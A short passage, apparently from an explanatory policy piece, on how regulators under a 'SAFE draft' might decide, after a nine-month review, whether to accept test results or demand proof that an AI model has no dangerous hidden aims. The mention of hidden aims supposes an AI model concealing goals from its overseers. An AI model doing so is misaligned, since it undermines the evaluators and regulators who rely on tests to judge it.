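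A delay does not settle this disagreement. After nine months the reviewers may still have found nothing wrong, and someone has to decide whether that is enough. Under the SAFE draft, the officials who write the safety standards would probably make that decision. They could require evidence that a model has no dangerous hidden aims, which no company can yet provide, or they could accept good test results and let the research continue.
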